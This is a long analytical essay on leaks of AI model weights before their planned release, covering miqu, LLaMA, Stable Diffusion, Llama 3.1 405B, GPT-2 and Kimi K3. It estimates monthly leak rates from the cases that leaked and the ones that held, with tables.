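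The leaked model was good by the standards of early 2024. The converted copy averaged 76.59 on the six tests of Hugging Face's public leaderboard, including 75.49 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the model equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open-weight model, in most early community tests. It beat Mistral Medium in some, and in one it came second only to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Hobbyists ran these tests in a few days. However, a commenter under Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* who had tried the model thought it was middling for its size and refused too many requests.

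Before the leak, people could already download Mixtral for free, and it was roughly comparable to miqu for many purposes. Miqu was somewhat better, but it did not give the public a new kind of ability.

### Mistral's response

Mensch commented on the uploader's Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not demand that the files come down. The Decoder took this as a joke and reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to remove the model. There is no public record of Mistral asking Hugging Face to do anything, whereas Meta had asked within days for LLaMA to be removed.

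An ordinary user requested the removal in a discussion titled Hugging Face's *Ethical issue(s)*. The user argued that the site should take the model down unless the uploader explained its origin, both out of respect for Mistral and to avoid setting a precedent that would discourage other companies. Most of the replies were hostile or facetious. One user was already sharing the files by torrent, and another promised to upload them again if they disappeared. A third asked Hugging Face's staff to contact Mistral before removing anything, since the company did not seem to care. No one from Hugging Face visibly replied, and the files were still there in April 2025.

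It is also unclear whether the watermark helped Mistral find the leaker. Within three days of the upload, Mensch said that the source was an employee of a particular kind of customer, which would fit with a different fingerprint in each customer's copy. But "watermarked" could also mean that every copy carried the same mark, which would show only that the model was Mistral's. Mistral could have identified the customer in some other way, for example because only one had received that version or because the customer admitted the leak. Mensch did not name the customer or say what happened to the employee. He also did not explain how he identified the source, so the case is not evidence that watermarks can trace a leak.

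### Why a developer might let an old model go

Mistral never explained why it was so relaxed about the leak, but it had several plausible reasons. The model was four months old, and the company had better ones. It launched its next flagship, Mistral Large, on 26 February, four weeks after the leak, according to the timeline in Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*. Customers who wanted the best model, technical support, or a clear legal right to use what they were running would still have to come to Mistral.

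A takedown would also have achieved little, as Meta had already found. It might have damaged Mistral's standing with the hobbyists and independent developers it was trying to attract, since openness was its main selling point. By joking about the leak, Mensch kept their goodwill and got some free publicity. He ended his statement by saying that Mistral had made good progress since then and that people should "stay tuned", which VentureBeat read as a hint of a model to match GPT-4.

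This leniency may encourage later leaks. An employee at another customer who saw the episode could reasonably conclude that the chief executive would respond to a leak with nothing worse than a joke. Mistral may have dealt with the customer severely in private, but that would not deter people who never heard about it.

After the leak, when it launched Mistral Large, Mistral AI still offered to let customers run its models in their own environments with access to the weights. The company's 2026 documentation, *Deployment*, directs users of commercial models to cloud providers or Mistral's own computing service, and suggests local use only for the open-weight models. This looks more cautious, but Mistral could have had other reasons for the change, and big customers may still negotiate private arrangements.

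Mensch called miqu old compared with Mistral's newer work. A developer holding back a model for safety reasons could not dismiss a leak so easily, because a leaked model's age matters much less to people defending computer systems than whether they have fixed the flaws the model can find.

### Customers as a route for leaks

Mistral shared the model with only "a few selected customers", compared with the hundreds or thousands of researchers who may have had LLaMA, but each customer is an organisation, and anyone there who can reach the files can copy them. Suppose five customers each give 40 employees access, and each employee has the same one in a thousand chance of leaking as in the LLaMA example. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18%, compared with 0.5% if only one person at each customer had access. These numbers are invented, but a developer should probably consider how many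 people can reach each copy as well as how many companies have one.

Neither the contract nor the watermark prevented this leak. A contract gives a company good reason to protect the weights, because it could lose its supplier or be sued, but the employee who uploads them may not share that concern or even know the terms, which in this case remain private. A watermark deters only someone who knows about it and worries about being caught, and if Mensch was right about the motive, this leaker acted out of enthusiasm.

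The damage was limited because the customer had an old model, and Mistral's newer models did not leak with it. Other developers could limit their losses by giving customers only older or weaker models. That would not work for testing before an open-weight release, because outside testers need the version that the developer is about to publish. If the developer sends them copies, a leak will expose that version before its release.

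## Image models and later language models that got out early

Neither Meta nor Mistral had set a date for publishing its leaked model. Other developers have had models leak shortly before a planned release, and these cases show more directly how leaks affect a release schedule. The weights usually got out between one day and three weeks early. As far as outsiders can tell, the developers had planned to do little in that time that would have made the models safer.

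### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stable Diffusion is a model that makes images from written descriptions. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway led its development, and the company Stability AI paid for much of the computing and managed the release. Stability AI released the model in stages, starting with a hosted version. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day with that version. The announcement also opened the next stage, which let approved researchers download the weights from Hugging Face. Just over a thousand researchers had access by the following week, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).

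Stability promised a public release "soon" but gave no date. On 18 August ETCentric still expected it "in the coming weeks", but the weights may already have been on 4chan. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the reported leak to 17 August, and another account written that autumn implies 19 August. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a study of release methods, places the leak 12 days after the hosted version opened. Stability published the weights on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*), three to five days after the reported leak.

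The leak may have shortened the closed period by more than that, because Stability could have brought the release forward once the files were circulating. Four days is rather short for "the coming weeks". But Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes several weeks of preparation with Hugging Face and other partners, which suggests the release was nearly ready. The announcement doesn't mention a leak.

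Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The approved researchers are the obvious suspects because there were so many of them, but someone at a partner organisation could also have done it.

Whoever downloaded the leaked files probably got a model very close to the public release. The researchers had version 1.3, trained for 440,000 steps, and the public received version 1.4, trained for 470,000. Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so anyone with a good gaming card could run either version immediately, without waiting for the compression work that made LLaMA practical on home computers.

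### What Stability did with its closed period

For the public release, Stability said it had prepared a licence, a safety classifier, and improvements based on data from the beta test. The licence and classifier were its main protections against misuse, and neither could do much once people had the weights.

The licence allowed commercial use but made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) considers such terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model. The safety classifier was a separate program that checked each finished image and blocked sexual ones, so users could turn it off without changing the model. On the day of the release, Stability said that users could adjust or remove the classifier, the Taipei Times (2022) reported. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) records that users easily got around the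 filters and that pornography made with offshoots of the model spread quickly, including images of real people who had not consented.

Someone using the leaked files without a filter on 17 August could do roughly what anyone could do on 22 August by switching the filter off. A few more days of secrecy would have protected people for those days, but probably no longer.

The more serious problem was in the training data. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Stability's collaborators had trained the model on weakly curated images from the internet, including a substantial amount of pornography and some child sexual abuse material. The beta test reportedly included no test of how easily people could make sexual images of real individuals. Fixing the training data would have meant filtering it and retraining the model, which Stability could not have done between 17 and 22 August.

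### Harm from the leak and harm from the release

The AI Incident Database records that 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked model. The entry relies on one TechCrunch article about the model's first week and does not separate images made before the official release from those made after. OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022), an entry in an automated monitor of news reports, describes fake celebrity nudes and reports that Reddit banned several communities for sharing such content. That entry is dated 24 August, two days after the developers made the weights available for anyone to download.

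The harm to the people in those images was real, but the leak can account for only a small part of it. Much of the later abuse also depended on tools that did not exist in August. The most important was probably DreamBooth, a method of fine-tuning an image model on three to five photographs of a person so that it can draw that person in any scene. *Video Deepfake Abuse* dates its release to September 2022 and explains that early users mostly made pictures of celebrities, whose faces appeared often in the training data, whereas DreamBooth let them target anyone with a few photos on social media.

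Outside programmers made an open version of DreamBooth that worked with Stable Diffusion in 12 days. Over the next 25 days, they cut its hardware requirements by 79%, according to Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* (2022). They could not start until DreamBooth's creators had described the method, so a leak a few days before the official release is unlikely to have sped up this work much.

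### SDXL 0.9, July 2023

Another leak cut short a closed period at Stability in early July 2023. The company had given researchers a preview of its next big image model, SDXL 0.9, and the weights got out. Stability published version 1.0 on 26 July, about three weeks later.

The preview was an unfinished model, so people who downloaded it had a good reason to switch when the better version came out. That limits the damage from a leak if the finished model is also safer. It helps less with people who want to abuse the model, since they can keep whichever version has fewer restrictions.

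SDXL has since become a common tool for making sexual images of real people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied 4chan threads in which users request and share such images. It collected 4,216 working links to models, 1,451 of which their publishers described as sexually explicit. Many of the shared models were LoRAs, small add-ons that teach an existing model a particular face or style. SDXL was the most common base for them, at 35.9%, ahead of the newer model Flux at 29.5%. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets in the images, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies of other sites.

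These figures describe abuse years after Stability openly released SDXL 1.0. They are evidence about the consequences of open release, and perhaps about how long a model stays useful for abuse, but they provide little evidence about those three weeks in July. If SDXL 0.9 had never leaked, the same people could have built the same add-ons from 26 July.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the right to publish

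In October 2022 Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability, which had been holding the model back, called this a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to take the model down. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread opened on behalf of Hugging Face, julien-c wrote that the site knew of no agreement between the two companies and was waiting for a formal legal request. Hugging Face marked the page as disputed and invited both companies to explain themselves in the thread.

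Runway's chief executive did so, writing that there had been no breach because the model continued work by Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, who had made their research and code public the year before. He also thanked Stability for its "compute donation", treating the company as a sponsor although it had called itself the owner. Stability's legal team then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

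Daniel Jeffries, then Stability's chief information officer, wrote that the company had chosen not to release Stable Diffusion 1.5 as quickly as earlier versions because regulators and the public wanted it to do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses. Commenters in the thread connected the delay to Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from California who had taken her concerns about the model to national security officials. They also complained that Stability had been promising the release for weeks. The company had set no firm date, so nobody can say how many days it lost. Its next public version, Stable Diffusion 2.0, came out in November.

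This was a dispute over who may publish a model rather than a weight leak, because Runway was one of the model's several developers. It published the model openly under its own name, unlike a customer's employee uploading files anonymously. Runway's action would look much more like a leak if it had signed a contract giving Stability the final say, but no such contract has become public. Stability's retreat suggests that its legal position was weak, although it may just have decided that fighting its own collaborators would look bad.

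Version 1.5 continued earlier Stable Diffusion models, whose licence lets anyone distribute models derived from them. One commenter argued more broadly from this that nobody could steal any version, since the developers had already given everyone the right to share it. That conclusion goes too far, because permission to share a derived model helps people who obtained a copy properly, but does not oblige the maker of a new version to hand one over or excuse breaking into the maker's computers.

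That same month, the commenter applied this reasoning to NovelAI, a company that ran a paid image service on its own version of Stable Diffusion. Intruders had got into NovelAI's code repositories, and its model had ended up on 4chan. NovelAI had no plan to publish the weights, so the leak did not disrupt a release schedule. But the case shows that a model can leak even when its developer has not given copies to researchers or customers.

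Whoever had the right to publish, the practical loss was probably small, because people had been able to download the very similar version 1.4 since August. Another commenter pointed out that users had learned to disable its filter almost at once. Still, any developer that builds a model with partners should agree in writing on who decides the release date, because otherwise any one partner can end the closed period early.

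A developer can also publish weights too early by mistake. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and withdrew them within about a day because it had missed a required test for toxic output. As with a leak, Microsoft could not get the weights back, because users had already copied and reposted them.

### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model at the time, on 23 July 2024, but the weights had been circulating since the day before. According to *最大405B* (2024), a Chinese blog post, they first appeared on Hugging Face on the afternoon of 22 July, Beijing time, and the official release came at 23:00 on the 23rd. Somebody turned the files into a torrent. The leak ended the closed period between 29 and 35 hours early.

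Reports disagree about where the files came from. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) first says the leak came from a GitHub page belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but also says the weights had been on Hugging Face before somebody deleted them. These were probably two separate leaks. *Llama-3.1?405B参数?开源却是最好的模型?* (2024), another Chinese blog post, says the Azure project contained the model's test scores. The weights most likely came from Hugging Face, since GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* also traces them to a repository there.

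How they became public on Hugging Face is less certain. NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, suggests that the repository's owner failed to make it private in time. This is plausible, because developers and their partners often upload large files in advance to be ready for release day. But no other account gives this explanation, and NewBeeNLP does not name the owner. Wallstreetcn raises the possibility that Meta leaked the model on purpose, which it calls an "old tradition", citing the first LLaMA. The evidence in the first LLaMA leak pointed to an approved recipient, and nothing public suggests that Meta arranged either leak.

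The reports also give two file sizes, about 764 and 820 gigabytes, which are the same size in different units. 扬帆创投, a Chinese site for companies expanding abroad, lists the torrent at 763.48 GiB. One GiB (gibibyte) is 2³⁰ bytes, or about 1.074 gigabytes, so the torrent was about 820 gigabytes. The model's 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the torrent was big enough to hold a complete copy, unlike the compressed files in the miqu leak.

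Few people could have done much with the leaked model before the official release. Wallstreetcn reported download speeds of around 14 megabytes per second, so the 820 gigabytes would have taken more than 16 hours to download. Even someone who started as soon as the files appeared would have had less than 20 hours with the model before everyone else. They would also have needed several data-centre chips to run it. Even compressed to 5 bits each, the weights take up about 250 gigabytes, roughly ten times the memory of a high-end gaming card in 2024.

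There is also no sign that Meta planned to use that last day to make the model safer. A model card, which describes a model and its testing, leaked at about the same time. According to 扬帆创投's summary, Meta had already tested whether the model could help people with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks, and had assessed risks to children. Meta's official download page on Hugging Face requires people to accept a licence and share their contact details. The leak let some people avoid that step, but this would have mattered only if Meta could have used those details to prevent misuse.

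### Leaked scores, names and folders

In the days before the Llama 3.1 release, people described at least four things as leaks. Dataconomy (2024) reported that test scores had "leaked" on a Reddit forum for people who run language models at home. Google's search index briefly listed a download page that was still empty. Somebody posted the model card, and somebody else posted the weights, the only one of these leaks that gave anyone the model.

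Leaked test scores and model names can embarrass a developer, help a rival plan its own announcement, and tell attackers that a model is coming and roughly how good it will be. But they don't let anyone run the model. Headlines seldom distinguish these leaks from leaks of weights, so a careless count of "leaked models" would include many cases in which the closed period was not cut short.

A few days before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, their names and some technical settings appeared on Hugging Face. People were watching closely because these were OpenAI's first open-weight models since GPT-2, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. The settings included details such as the number of layers in each model, which are useless to an attacker without the weights.

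Nvidia had a similar accident that December. According to Winkler's *Innovative and almost completely open-source*, an employee preparing the release of Nemotron 3 Nano mistakenly uploaded the parent of the intended folder to Hugging Face, and a Reddit user noticed. NVIDIA (2025) announced the model shortly afterwards, on 15 December. Winkler does not say whether the folder contained complete weights or whether anyone downloaded them, so the leak may have exposed only names and files, not a working model.

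No weight leak in 2025 or 2026 seems to have been as prominent as those of LLaMA and miqu. Intruders reached weights at Fireworks AI in autumn 2026, but those weights are not known to have become public. A leak of a less famous model could easily have gone unreported, especially if the developer released the model a few days later and did not want to draw attention to the mistake.

### Losing days and losing months

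When a developer was going to publish the weights anyway, a leak causes only the harm that would not have happened on the original schedule. This includes at least the misuse before the planned release date. The harm can be greater if the leak also lets people start building harmful tools sooner, because all the later misuse then comes earlier too.

A simple example shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose one person misuses a model on the first day after it becomes available, two on the second day, and so on. After *t* days there are about *t*²/2 cases of misuse. If the developer publishes on schedule, there are about 5,000 cases in the first 100 days. If the weights leak five days early, people have had them for 105 days by the same date, and the total is about 5,500, which is 10% more. If they leak 90 days early, the total is about 18,000, more than three and a half times as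 many as with the scheduled release.

These numbers are invented, and the example probably exaggerates the harm from a short leak because it assumes that every later development arrives earlier by the same amount. DreamBooth's timing, for instance, depended on when its researchers were ready. But the example still shows why losing three months is much worse than losing five days, even when nobody uses the time to improve the model.

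The difference grows if the developer is using the time to fix something. Stability's Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, was much less able to produce sexual images than the version released in August. Fortune (2022) reported that Emad Mostaque, the company's chief executive, told users it had to stop the model from making either images of children or pornographic images, because allowing both was a recipe for disaster. If Stability had waited for this version before publishing any weights, the closed period would have lasted about three months longer. A leak of the August version during those months would have defeated the purpose of waiting, since people who wanted the unrestricted model could have kept using it indefinitely.

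Stability had already published the unrestricted version itself. One commenter on version 1.5 predicted that adding restrictions later would only make fewer people upgrade. Even a restricted first release would have given imperfect protection, because users can train a model on new images to restore what its developer removed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found 1,451 explicit models, which suggests that many people are willing to do this work and share the results. But retraining would have taken them some time and skill, and the first users on 4chan in August 2022 needed very little of either.

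*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that substantial research into a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. By that standard, Stability's first closed period was too short to accomplish much even without a leak, and so was Meta's last day with Llama 3.1. These leaks did little additional harm partly because the developers had planned little work for the time they lost.

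Losing a few days could matter far more for a model that finds security flaws. Suppose a developer gives software companies two weeks with such a model before publishing it, and the companies plan to release their fixes on the thirteenth day. A leak on the twelfth day shortens the closed period by only two days, but it gives attackers the model while every user is still unprotected. The companies could release the fixes early if they had finished testing them. A developer can reduce this risk by asking companies to release each fix as soon as it is ready.

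## How often closed periods have held, counted by who had the weights

To estimate a leak rate, we also need to count the closed periods that held. These are harder to find than the leaks, and two of the best known, GPT-2 and Kimi K3, are not clear-cut because outsiders received copies before the public did.

### GPT-2 and its four partners

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It released the next two sizes in May and August. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). No one has reported that this version leaked in the 264 days between the announcement and its release.

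The delay had no fixed end. In August, OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it planned to release the model "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the smaller model changed the plan. It released the model in November. Others had released larger language models by then, but OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

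OpenAI was probably not the only holder of the weights for most of that time. Packt Hub's *OpenAI two new versions and the output dataset of GPT-2 out* (2019) reported on 7 May that the company had shared the two largest versions with partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) names four partners: Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Each signed a legal agreement to receive the model, used a secure interface to generate text, or did both. Texas was studying text from fine-tuned versions, which is hard to do without the weights. Cornell was testing how readily people believed the model's articles, which required only generated text. OpenAI therefore held GPT-2's weights alone for up to 82 days, followed by about 182 days in which as many as four other organisations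 had copies.

GPT-2's closed period held, but the secrecy mattered less by the end because a substitute had already been published. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that holding the model back could not stop motivated people from replicating it, since OpenAI had already described it.

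### Kimi K3 and its hosts

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026, promised the weights by 27 July, and published them that day, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page still showed a countdown to the release less than two days before the deadline. No credible report of an early leak has surfaced.

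The idea for Moonshot's wait came from the developers of vLLM, free software that many companies use to run models, and safety was not the reason for it. vLLM (2026) explains that its programmers used to have to keep up with changes that a model's developer was still making in the last days before launch. A gap between announcement and release let them test against the final version and gave the public a date instead of "coming soon".

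That testing required copies outside Moonshot. Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* thanks Moonshot for early access to the weights, which total more than 1.4 terabytes. vLLM says both its team and Moonshot had to approve each partner, to keep pre-release files from spreading widely. The number of partners is not public. Willison (2026) counted seven companies selling access to K3 through one marketplace on release day, but a company could do that without an early copy. Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes offering the model from the first day using only the public download.

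Hosts are probably safer recipients than researchers. According to Umans AI, selected hosts now typically share revenue with the developer in return for carrying the first day's traffic, and a host that leaked a model would be giving away what it was about to sell. But an employee may still leak a model when the company has reason not to, as happened with Mistral's customer.

### Models that stayed with the developer

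Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 also ended in a planned release. Its security partners used the model in controlled environments, so Z.ai appears to have been the only one with the weights.

Elon Musk's company xAI has opened older Grok models after newer ones replaced them. Musk said on 11 March 2024 that xAI would open the first Grok, and the weights followed within days, according to The Verge's *xAI open sources Grok*. In August 2025 the company published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* describes as xAI's best model of 2024. Musk promised to open Grok 3 "in about 6 months", according to The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025).

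Grok 3 had launched in February 2025, so the promise implied a closed period of about a year. When the six months were up, Musk again confirmed that a release was coming, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* recounts that about a year after the original promise, users were complaining that xAI still had not released the model. Nothing leaked, but the closed period ran well past its planned end, which extended the time in which a leak could happen.

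Most of the months without a known leak come from hosted models whose developers never planned to publish them. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude became available in March 2023, and Google's Gemini in December 2023. None is known to have leaked by December 2025. Bengio and colleagues looked for confirmed thefts and found none, and a public download would surely have counted as one. The developers' custody is not quite sole, since large cloud companies also serve some of these models to their own customers.

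### Two gated models with an unclear record

Meta offered OPT-175B, a large language model, to researchers on request from May 2022. Google DeepMind has offered academics the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, since November 2024. These look like the best examples of widely shared copies that stayed private, but there is little evidence for either. Vice reported that LLaMA was the first leak of its kind, which would mean OPT-175B had not leaked by March 2023. For AlphaFold 3, the only evidence is the lack of prominent reports of a leak, and a leaked biology model would attract fewer hobbyists and journalists than a leaked chatbot. The main estimates below leave both models out, and a separate estimate adds them.

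### Leaked and held cases together

The last column gives the months during which each model could have leaked under that form of custody.

| Model | Who had copies | Planned length | Actual length | Outcome and route | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared copies** | | | | | |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | About 1,000 approved researchers | Release "soon", no date | 7–9 days | Leaked on 4chan, source unknown | 0.3 |
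| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers, number unknown | Open-ended | 6–7 days | Leaked by torrent, apparently from a recipient's copy | 0.2 |
| SDXL 0.9, 2023 | Researchers | Until version 1.0 was ready | About two weeks | Leaked, route unclear | 0.4 |
| miqu, 2024 | A few business customers | Open-ended | At most 123 days | Leaked by a customer's employee | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Unclear, probably launch partners | Until 23 July 2024 | Ended 29–35 hours early | Leaked, probably from a Hugging Face repository | 0.3 (assumed) |
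| GPT-2, from May 2019 | Up to four research partners | Open-ended, later "a few months" | 182 days | Held | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Selected hosts and software developers | 11 days | 11 days | Held | 0.4 |
| **Sole custody** | | | | | |
| NovelAI's image model, 2022 | The company | Open-ended | Short, exact length unknown | Leaked after an intrusion | 0 (assumed) |
| GPT-2, to May 2019 | OpenAI | Open-ended | Up to 82 days | Held | 2.7 |
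| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Z.ai | Two weeks | About two weeks | Held | 0.5 |
| Grok 3, 2025–26 | xAI | Open-ended for 6 months, then "about 6 months" | More than planned | Held | 12 |
| GPT-4 and successors | OpenAI | Open-ended | To December 2025 | Held | 33 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Open-ended | To December 2025 | Held | 33 |
| Gemini | Google | Open-ended | To December 2025 | Held | 24 |
| **Record unclear** | | | | | |
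| OPT-175B | Approved researchers | Open-ended | To March 2023 | No known leak | 10 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Approved academics | Open-ended | To December 2026 | No known leak | 25 |

The count leaves out Stable Diffusion 1.5 and WizardLM-2 because each was released by someone with a claim to publish it. The count of Grok 3's months stops in February 2026, when the promised six months ran out. The ten days for Llama 3.1 405B are a guess based on Kimi K3, since nobody has said when Meta first placed the files outside the company.

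### Turning cases into rates

The simplest estimate of a leak rate is the number of leaks divided by the number of months exposed. When there have been no leaks, this gives zero, which is too confident, so an upper limit is more useful. If leaks occur at a constant rate of *r* per month, the chance of getting through *N* months without one is e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. A rate above 3/*N* would therefore have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time, so statisticians take 3/*N* as the 95% upper limit.

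Sixty months without a leak are still consistent with a leak rate of up to about 5% a month. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 months without a leak, or 25 years at a single laboratory.

Leaving out NovelAI, the closed periods under sole custody total about 105 months (2.7 + 0.5 + 12 + 33 + 33 + 24), with no leaks. This puts the upper limit on the leak rate at 3/105, or 2.9% a month.

The closed periods with shared copies total 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 4.0 + 0.3 + 6.0 + 0.4, or 11.6 months, with five leaks, which is 0.43 leaks per month. A closed period can end only once, so the chance that it ends within a month is 1 − e^(−0.43), or 35%. Luck could easily have produced a few more or fewer leaks. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, five observed leaks are compatible with a true average of 1.6 to 11.7 over the same months, which puts the monthly chance between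 13% and 63%.

| Group | Leaks | Months | Estimated leak rate per month | 95% limit or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole custody, without NovelAI | 0 | 105 | – | up to 2.9% |
| Sole custody, with NovelAI | 1 | 105 | 1% | 0.02% to 5% |
| Shared copies, all | 5 | 11.6 | 35% | 13% to 63% |
| – open-ended (LLaMA, miqu, GPT-2) | 2 | 10.2 | 18% | 2% to 51% |
| – release near (Stable Diffusion, SDXL 0.9, Llama 3.1, Kimi K3) | 3 | 1.4 | 88% | 36% to nearly 100% |
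| Shared copies, adding OPT-175B and AlphaFold 3 | 5 | 46.6 | 10% | 3% to 22% |

The 88% figure should not be taken literally, because it rests on six weeks of exposure, most of them from models that are in the table because they leaked. Adding just OPT-175B and AlphaFold 3 cuts the overall estimate for shared copies from 35% to 10%, and neither model's record is well documented. The estimate depends far more on which models that didn't leak someone happens to know about than on the number of leaks.

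NovelAI's leak belongs in the count because it shows that weights can leak even when only the developer has them. But the count leaves out the months in which many other small companies ran private models without a leak. A rate of 1% is therefore probably too high for small companies in general, and it may not apply to the large laboratories at all.

Developers had publicly committed to at least a rough end date in three of the cases: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the last six months of Grok 3's planned delay. None leaked. But the three cases add up to only 6.9 months, which is too little to show that people will wait for a model once they know when it is coming. A true leak rate as high as 35% a month would still be compatible with them.

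### Do leaks follow shared copies?

Five of the six leaks in the table involved shared copies, although those cases account for only about a tenth of the months. If it made no difference who had the weights, each leak would have had about a 10% chance of involving a shared copy, and the chance of five or more out of six doing so would be about 1 in 20,000. Including OPT-175B and AlphaFold 3 raises that chance to about 1 in 80.

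These odds look stronger than they are, because the cases are not a random sample. The groups also differ in more than who had the weights. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, observes that laboratories with the most advanced models tend to keep their internals secured. A company that considers a model too valuable to share will probably also spend more on guarding it, and that spending may explain some of the difference between the groups.

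Still, sharing weights very likely raises the risk of a leak. In the LLaMA and miqu cases, the evidence points directly to a recipient, and neither leak could have happened that way if the files had stayed with the developer.

The small number of recipients explains GPT-2's lack of leaks at least as well as careful vetting and a negotiated contract do. About a thousand researchers had Stable Diffusion for roughly eight days before it leaked, which is one leak in about 263 recipient-months, or 0.4% per recipient per month. If OpenAI's four GPT-2 partners had been no more trustworthy than those researchers, the expected number of leaks over six months would have been 0.09, with a 91% chance of none. The real rate for Stable Diffusion is uncertain, because the estimate rests on one leak and Stability admitted researchers gradually. But four recipients over six months are far too few to show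 that OpenAI's partners were unusually careful.

### When in a closed period leaks happen

Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and SDXL 0.9 all leaked within about two weeks of going out to researchers. A rough test is to split the shared cases at day 14, leaving out Llama 3.1 405B because its starting date is unknown. Across these cases, the first two weeks total 67 days and include three leaks, while the later days total 277 and include one, miqu. The early leak rate per day is therefore about 12 times the later one.

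This pattern can appear simply because some models have many more recipients than others, so it does not establish that a model which survives its first two weeks is fairly safe. Suppose every recipient has a constant 0.4% monthly chance of leaking. Half of all models sent to a thousand people would leak within about five days, while it would take about 43 months for half of those sent to four people to leak. Pooling the two groups gives a burst of early leaks followed by a long quiet stretch, although no recipient has become less likely to leak.

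A real early peak in leaks is also plausible, because people are most excited about a model when it is new, and anyone inclined to share it can do so the day it arrives. LLaMA fits this explanation well. Mistral's customers may have received miqu at any time from late September to January, so the timing of its leak isn't evidence either way.

The other suspected danger is the run-up to launch, when developers send files to hosts and upload them to public platforms. Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest case. The misplaced Nemotron folder and the early appearance of gpt-oss's settings suggest that staff make mistakes at this stage, though neither is known to have given the public a working model. Stable Diffusion also leaked three to five days before its release, but its research period lasted only 12 days, so any leak would have been close to both the start and the end.

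For leaks before launch, counting releases makes more sense than counting months. Björkegren lists 23 open-weight releases by major developers from late 2022 to 2025. If Llama 3.1 405B was the only one to leak in the days before launch, the risk was about 4% per launch, with a 95% range of 0.1% to 22%. The estimate is rough because nobody has recorded how many of those developers gave hosts an early copy, and a leak one day before launch could easily have escaped notice.

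The true figure is probably towards the lower end, judging by Kimi K3. vLLM lists Kimi K2, K2-Thinking, K2.5 and Kimi Linear as earlier models it supported from release day. Modal, another hosting company, also worked with Moonshot to have K3 running on release day. Preparing for such launches usually means testing the real model in advance, so pre-release copies have probably gone out many times without leaking.

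### Which way the errors run

Closed periods that pass without a leak rarely make the news, which pushes the estimates up. The effect is largest for shared copies, because companies rarely disclose whom they gave files to or when. Kimi K3's early copies are on record mainly because the hosts were proud of their engineering. Mistral kept offering weights to business customers after miqu, and nobody outside the company knows how many accepted. Bringing the shared-copy estimate down to 3%, the upper limit for sole custody, would take about 160 more months without a leak. A few dozen customers or research groups quietly holding different models for several months each would add up to that many.

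The count covers public leaks, not quiet theft, so treating 2.9% as an upper limit on the chance that *some* attacker has the model is too optimistic. OpenAI had the same problem when it monitored public forums for misuse of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues found talk of misuse but no sign of working tools, and warned that governments and sophisticated criminal groups are much harder to observe. Public leaks that nobody reported also make the estimates too low.

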